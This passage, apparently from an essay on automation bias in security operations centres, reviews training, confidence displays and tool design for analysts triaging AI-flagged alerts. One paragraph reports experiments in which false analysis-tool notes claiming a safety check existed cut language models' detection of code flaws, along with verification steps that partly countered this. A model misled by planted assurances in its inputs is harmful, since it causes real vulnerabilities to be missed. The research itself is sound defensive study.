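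Feedback on planted errors would also show analysts how a tool fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias, but notes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A practice queue can also contain far more attacks than a live one, which may help analysts learn to recognise them. In an experiment cited in the 2023 study of false alarm rates, people who had practised on more real threats were later better at recognising them. To measure individual analysts, the SOC would need to plant many errors in the queue. An analyst who catches 12 out of 20 has an observed success rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 81%.

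Some SOCs already review closed alerts regularly. Sophos has analysts check a sample, but it uses the results to measure and retrain its model. If a SOC hides the model's verdict during the review, analysts also get practice working without the tool, at no extra time. The evidence that such practice helps is again indirect. The junior analysts who did best in Microsoft's trial may have done so because they had practiced more recently.

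Of these methods, confidence displays have been tested on people the least. Scores are calibrated if they match how often alerts turn out to be malicious, so that about 20% of alerts scoring 0.2 are malicious. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing analysts a calibrated score together with a recommendation that takes account of how serious each kind of mistake is. It counts a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the system recommends escalation when the score is above 1/11, or about 9%. The paper reports that this reduced the weighted total of mistakes by orders of magnitude.

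No analyst saw the display, however. A fixed rule stood in for the analyst, escalating alerts above 70% with the uncalibrated score and above about 9% with the calibrated one. Lowering the threshold that far would catch many more attacks regardless of what the screen showed. The design's safeguard, which escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%, has no effect in this test because the rule already escalates those alerts. The simulation is a good argument for choosing thresholds by cost, but it provides no evidence about how people respond to confidence figures.

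Analysts may also remove the uncertainty that a tool reports. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts deleted the AI assistant's statements of uncertainty from 26 of 108 reports before filing them. This was often reasonable, because they had information about the network that the assistant lacked. But later readers of those reports will not know that the assistant had flagged any uncertainty.

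### Why the West Point result does not show that training works

The study by Kahn and colleagues can look like proof that training protects people from wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of about the same age who had attended university. Everyone used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

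When the AI's advice was wrong and the aircraft's features were visible, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public's, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower largely because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

The experiment did not include any training, and the two groups differed in other ways. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. Guessing would give 50%, so many members of the public had little reason to prefer their own answer to the advice. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot account for every difference between a military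 academy and the public of nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference in results.

One of their results counts against general AI education as the explanation. In a statistical model that controlled for group, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The measure was crude, though, and its knowledge component used only two quiz questions.

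The cadets did pay attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told that it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Telling analysts when a model was last tested is therefore worthwhile, but some may need to learn how to use that information.

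Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This is probably a poor measure of distrust. The calculation uses about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept their first answer because it was already right.

### What official programmes ask for

According to academy documents that Kahn and colleagues quote, every West Point cadet learns to work responsibly with AI and computing tools, and those who study them further move from basic concepts to applied expertise. The academy's 2024–25 theme, "The Human and the Machine", covered how leaders should handle autonomous systems and AI in war.

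The same aim appears in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It calls for states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias.

Both programmes are military, but a SOC could adopt the same goals. It would have to add a test of whether people had met them, because neither quoted passage sets a standard for how often a trained person should catch a wrong recommendation. The Navy study also shows that analysts can listen to an explanation of a score and still not understand it. A practice queue with planted errors would be a more convincing test than attendance or a quiz.

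### Whether better tools do more than training

Oesch and colleagues drew a different lesson from their study. They put most of the responsibility on vendors, who should test their tools with real analysts and explain their scores better. If five out of six professionals do not claim to understand a score after a briefing and a chance to ask questions, it may well be easier to change the score than to train people to understand it.

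The university study supports this view, since analysts used the AI assistant more after it began attaching screenshots, without taking any course. They could also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions to match how they worked. When they had written the instructions themselves, their final reports shared a median of 98% of their text with the assistant's drafts, compared with 70% under the original instructions. But these figures measure how much analysts used the tool, not whether they got better at noticing its mistakes.

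Singh and colleagues tested accuracy directly, using an assistant that suggests which information to look at and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. It does not recommend an answer, so the person has no verdict to defer to. In a test with 13 people who were not SOC analysts, accuracy improved by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The best results came when the assistant made its suggestions once at the start, while repeated exchanges gave mixed results. The researchers trained the assistant on the choices of simulated analysts because they did not have enough real ones. The result is promising for such a small study, but professionals might gain less, since they already know what to look for.

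More explanation does not always help. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI. People tend to defer less when an answer is easy to check, so a good display should make checking faster. If the agent in the upload example had shown the receiving account next to its verdict, the analyst would have needed much less training to reach the right decision.

Liu and Gao's own experiments tested language models, not people, but they are relevant to SOCs that use such models to read other tools' output. The models searched code for security flaws with the help of an analysis tool's notes, some of which were false. A false assurance that the code contained a safety check reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Telling the models to treat the notes as claims to verify worked at first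 but failed on new data. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were wrong, improved one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

People may not behave in the same way, but SOCs could run the comparison on analysts by warning one group to be careful and requiring another to verify a specific claim before closing an alert.

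On present evidence, a SOC with little money should improve its displays first. Training would still matter because a display can show only the evidence its designers expected analysts to need. At 3CX, for example, somebody had to understand how little a clean VirusTotal result proved. Ndichu and colleagues also assume that analysts have some judgement when they call for interfaces that strengthen it rather than bypass it.

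### Keeping the work that builds judgement

Junior analysts have traditionally developed that judgement by triaging alerts, which SOCs are now automating. The university SOC depends on students who work 10 to 20 hours a week for one or two years, and it treats the job as part of their education. Banstola and colleagues gave their AI assistant only to analysts whom managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job, to reduce the chance that they would miss its mistakes. The safeguard therefore relied on skills the analysts had gained by doing the same work by hand.

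A newcomer who uses the assistant from the first day may never gain those skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that automation bias undermines competence because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. Liu and Gao mention a study of office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned very little. These are reasons for concern, but neither source followed security analysts long enough to measure a loss of skill.

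Some of the work that has been automated probably taught analysts little. Much of a shift at the university consisted of copying an address from one browser tab, pasting it into another and waiting. One analyst said the assistant took away "boring procedural tasks" and left more time to examine each alert in depth. If that is typical, automation could improve analysts' judgement, provided they spend the saved time on analysis rather than on closing more alerts.

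A SOC could have software collect the evidence for everyone, while new analysts spend their first six months deciding what it means without seeing an automated verdict. Experienced analysts could do the same for one shift a month. When the university's assistant was offline for maintenance, three of its regular users asked when it would be back, so a SOC should know how well its team works without such a tool. If it included past alerts with known outcomes in these shifts and recorded analysts' accuracy and time on them, it would see whether the team's skills were declining.
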